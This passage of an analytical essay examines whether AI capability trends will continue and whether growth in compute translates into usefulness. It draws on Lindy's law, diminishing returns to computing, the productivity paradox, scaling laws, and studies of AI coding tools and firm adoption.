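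The best-known reply to Ge and colleagues is *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It points out that the next model after their analysis was far above their curve. The essay agrees that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone analyses it. The United Nations made this mistake by repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off. Energy forecasters did the same when, year after year, they expected the growth of solar power to stop.

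For someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. One version of the rule says that a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of

t / (t + s)

of lasting at least s more. With t at seven years, AI's trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two. It has a 23% chance of lasting until 2050.

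The result depends on when one starts counting. If the current trend began in early 2024, it is less than three years old, and the chance that it ends within the next two years rises to over 40%. The rule also assumes that people encounter a trend at a random point in its life, but they usually notice a trend because it has been doing well, and some trends attract the most attention shortly before they break. The forecast that internet traffic would double every 100 days was most influential after the growth it was based on had ended.

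The essay's examples are also one-sided, apart from the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engines kept that record rising, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Forecasts of solar power have been both too high and too low. In an appendix on production, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar power has grown much faster than official forecasters expected, but it is still far from supplying 20% of all energy.

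Forecasts about AI have also been both too high and too low. OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute, based on about six years of data, was about 500 times too high by 2020. More recent forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, a researcher who later joined METR published predictions for the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written the following month, the same researcher found the predictions for software engineering already "much too conservative".

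## Does growth in capacity bring equal growth in usefulness?

Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would not show how much people will gain from them. Computing's longer record lets researchers compare the power of the machines in a given year with the results people got from them.

### Ten times the computing for each step

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for five fields. For each they fitted a straight line,

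outcome = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

in which b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Outcome | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of the program | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating of the program | 246 points |
| Weather | Average error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
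| Oil | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points |

Steady gains in usefulness took exponentially more computing. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at each turn has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of the boxes takes eight times the computation.

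The error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The fitted line between error and computing power implies that reducing the error to 2.0 °F would take about 1,000 times more computing power. If computing power grew by 50% a year, roughly its past rate at the US weather agency, that would take 17 years. At 20% a year, it would take 38 years.

Progress in chess and Go, as in AI ability, looks slow partly because of the units used to measure it. A program rated 242 points above another should score about 80% against it, or odds of four to one, so each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds by four. Degrees of temperature don't have this ambiguity, so the weather record is better evidence of diminishing returns.

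Thompson and colleagues also tried a power law, in which the outcome is proportional to computing power raised to a small exponent. They got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, so doubling computing power improves the outcome by 1 to 8%. This formula fits the data about as well as the logarithmic one, and returns diminish steeply under both.

How much computing power itself contributed is less certain. It accounts for 49 to 94% of the variation in outcomes, but software improved over the same years, and any two series that rise steadily will correlate. With a modern chess program, an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat in 1997. Tests at the weather agency, which let a calculation run for longer and check whether the forecast improves, show that more computing helps, but not how much of the past improvement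 it caused.

The protein result is based on five models, and the oil result is based on BP, the only one of four companies with usable data. BP's computing grew by about 70% a year. By these estimates, that growth should have added 10 percentage points a year to its success rate, while the rate fell by 14 points a year as easy sites ran out. That would be a net fall of 4 points a year for two decades, which is hard to believe.

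### Claasen's law and its exceptions

Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of the chip maker Philips Semiconductors, usually gets the credit for a general rule of this kind:

usefulness = log(technology)

*How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, in the electronics magazine Elektor, includes the idea that usefulness is "a logarithmic function of technology". On this view, if the capacity of chips doubles every two years, their usefulness rises by a fixed amount every two years. Swan (2009), in *Classen's law*, concluded that usefulness would grow exponentially only if technology grew doubly exponentially, and gave this as his reason for not believing in Kurzweil's Singularity.

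Elektor illustrates the pace of progress with travel. A horse cart covers 30 kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aircraft in a minute. The car saves the traveller 23 hours. The aircraft improves on the car by a larger factor, 60 instead of 24, but saves only another 59 minutes.

Claasen's law is a rule of thumb and can't be used to calculate percentage gains in usefulness, because the result depends on the unit of measurement. When a computer's memory doubles from 128 to 256 megabytes, the base-2 logarithm of the number of megabytes rises from 7 to 8, which looks like a 14% gain in usefulness. If the same memory is measured in bytes, the logarithm rises from 27 to 28, or by 4%. At most, the law can support the claim that each doubling is worth about as much as the one before.

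Video calls are a clear exception to Claasen's law, under which every doubling of capacity is equally useful. Suppose a watchable call needs 500 kilobits per second. A household that starts with a 28-kilobit modem and doubles its speed four times reaches 448, which is still too slow. The fifth doubling makes video calls possible. The sixth and seventh sharpen the picture, and later ones add almost nothing to the call.

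A video call needs a fast line at both ends. When 10% of households have one, only about 1% of pairs of households can see each other, and when half have one, a quarter of pairs can. A fast line therefore keeps getting more useful as other people get one, even after making it faster no longer helps.

Thresholds can also explain why the rule works as well as it does. If every tenfold increase in speed opens up one new use, and each use is worth about the same, total usefulness grows with the logarithm of speed. It grows faster if later uses are worth more than earlier ones, and it can stop growing when no further use is in sight. This happened with chess, where spending on the computers behind the leading programs peaked with the matches against Kasparov and then fell.

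### Computers everywhere but in the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour of work had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, roughly half the rate of the preceding decades, although the number of transistors on a chip had doubled many times. Economists call this the productivity paradox.

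Around 1995, US productivity growth rose to about 3% a year. Studies cited by Thompson and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement in the economy's efficiency in the late 1990s to information technology, along with more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974. Ten years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour 16% higher, which is worth a lot of money in an economy of that size. Transistor counts grew 32-fold in the same time under Moore's law. Productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% around 2005 and stayed low until the pandemic.

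The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. On this view, offices that put computers on desks but kept their old procedures were at the same stage as the factories with one large motor.

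In line with this explanation, each dollar a firm spent on computer hardware was associated with about $10 of additional value for the firm. Much of the difference plausibly reflects software, training and new ways of working that firms had to pay for separately. But computers were also a small part of all equipment in 1987, so even a large benefit from each would have been hard to see in national figures.

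Reorganisation can also explain why the boom ended. Reorganising a firm raises its productivity only once, so growth slows when most firms have done it. The slowdown also came shortly after clock speeds stalled, but much else changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the stall caused it.

### Small gains in error, sudden gains in ability

AI developers have their own version of diminishing returns in the scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, found that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls as a small power of training compute C:

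error = c × C^(−0.05)

where c is a constant. Ten times the compute reduces the error by 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, which is 8.6 years of growth at the recent pace of 5-fold a year. Over a few powers of ten this curve looks much like a logarithm, so it resembles Altman's remark that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. The exponent is also within the range that Thompson and colleagues found for older uses of computing.

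*From AGI to ASI* describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but says the simple formulas fail in some cases. It leaves open whether exponential growth in compute will bring linear or exponential growth in abilities.

A model's error in predicting text is a poor guide to its usefulness, because a smooth fall in error can produce a sudden gain on a particular task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model has the same chance e of failing at each, and one failure ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^50. Suppose also that a person would take an hour to do the task and 20 minutes to check the model's result, and that she does the whole task herself if the model has failed.

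| Error per step | Success on one step | Success on the whole task | Person's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 80 minutes |
| 5% | 95% | 8% | 75 minutes |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% | 63 minutes |
| 1.25% | 98.8% | 53% | 48 minutes |
| 0.6% | 99.4% | 73% | 36 minutes |

Success on a single step hardly changes from row to row, but success on the whole task rises from almost nothing to nearly three in four. Using the model wastes the person's time until it succeeds on a third of tasks, and then begins to save some. Video calls had a similar threshold. Someone who judged the model only by its usefulness would see no progress for two rows and then a breakthrough.

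Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can sometimes notice and fix its own mistakes, so the real curve can be flatter or steeper. The last column also has a minimum, because the person would still spend 20 minutes checking each task even if the model never failed. She could therefore do at most three times as many tasks as before.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Such a floor is visible in programming, where AI is most advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers active exactly a year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that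 work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| What they counted | Growth after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8-fold |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3-fold |

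The gain shrinks from code to release because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a formula in which the work coming from the stage below and human effort can barely replace each other. If the amount of incoming work grows by a factor x and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by

(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

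The two numbers behind this formula were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete, which only helps with writing code. Even if x is infinite, the first stage after writing code grows by a factor of only 1.59. After the four remaining stages, that becomes a 9% increase in releases. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, which is about the most this model allows for any tool that only writes code.

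Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with the stages after coding. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified, but it explains why better code-writing alone soon stops bringing further gains.

They also found a bottleneck beyond the developers. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

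Some of the measured gain may not come from the tools, because people tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for those who adopted agents. Counting releases also misses any increase in the improvements each one contains, and the release data leave out software that companies write for their own use. The data end in December 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply once a better model became available that autumn.

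Other studies found a smaller effect, or a negative one. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States, and that it raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%. This is far below the 180% increase in commits that Demirer and colleagues found, partly because they measured people who had adopted the newest tools. In an earlier randomised trial that they cite, AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive.

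### Firms, customers and revenue

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than its abilities have grown. In autumn 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and two years later about one in ten did, a doubling roughly every 18 months. Over the same two years the time horizon of the best models grew about 45-fold, from 4 minutes to 3 hours. The bureau has since broadened its question, so newer figures aren't directly comparable. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help or the whole business depends on AI.

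Figures from the AI companies suggest that usefulness can keep pace with capacity. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October, not far below the number of people online in 2005. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year up to 2025, faster than the training compute of leading models. If usefulness rose only with the logarithm of compute, we would expect each customer to pay a little more every year. Revenue can grow faster than that when new customers arrive, and when models become good enough to be worth trusting with a whole task.

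Revenue is good evidence that customers expect to benefit, but weaker evidence that they do benefit. AI companies charge largely by the amount of text a model processes, so a developer whose agent writes 17 times as much code pays even for the code that never reaches a user. Revenue therefore belongs nearer the top of the table of coding activity than the bottom.

### A normal technology, or a worker?

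In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course as electricity and computers. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people, firms and laws change, and it is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect large economic effects to take decades. In one of their examples, passing a lawyers' examination does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the examination doesn't test most of that job.

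Those who expect faster change reply that firms had to reorganise around electric motors and computers because these machines did only part of the work. A system that could do the whole job would fit into an existing firm much as a new employee does. It could also review the code, write the documentation and publish the release. It could even plan the reorganisation. *From AGI to ASI* adds that tasks still needing people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the reward for automating them too. The cost of running a given AI task is falling several-fold a year, so few firms would have to wait long to afford such a system.

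This reply is strong where the system can do the whole job, and most of the dispute is about how often it will be able to. Besides skill, a new employee needs access to records, someone who answers for her mistakes, and sometimes a licence. Greater skill at producing apps also doesn't give the public more time to use them.

The programming data allow a first test of the reply, because the newer tools take over more of the work. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and pull requests by 11%, so a bit under a third of the gain reached the review stage. With agents, commits rose by 109% and pull requests by 65%, so 60% of the gain reached review. That supports the reply, since the agents removed a bottleneck without a general reorganisation of the industry. The result is the opposite at the last stage, where releases rose 28% as much as commits with autocomplete but only 19% as much with agents.

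If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this last share should stay low for years even as models improve, and the firms that gain most should be those that have rebuilt their work around AI. The share should instead rise with each generation of models if the reply is right, even in firms that have changed little else. Revenue and benchmark scores should grow under either view, so they can't show which is right. A better test would take firms that adopted the same model at the same time and compare finished output per worker between those that reorganised and those that did not. If the reply is right, national productivity should also rise clearly within a few years of models doing whole jobs reliably, whereas computers took decades to produce such a rise.
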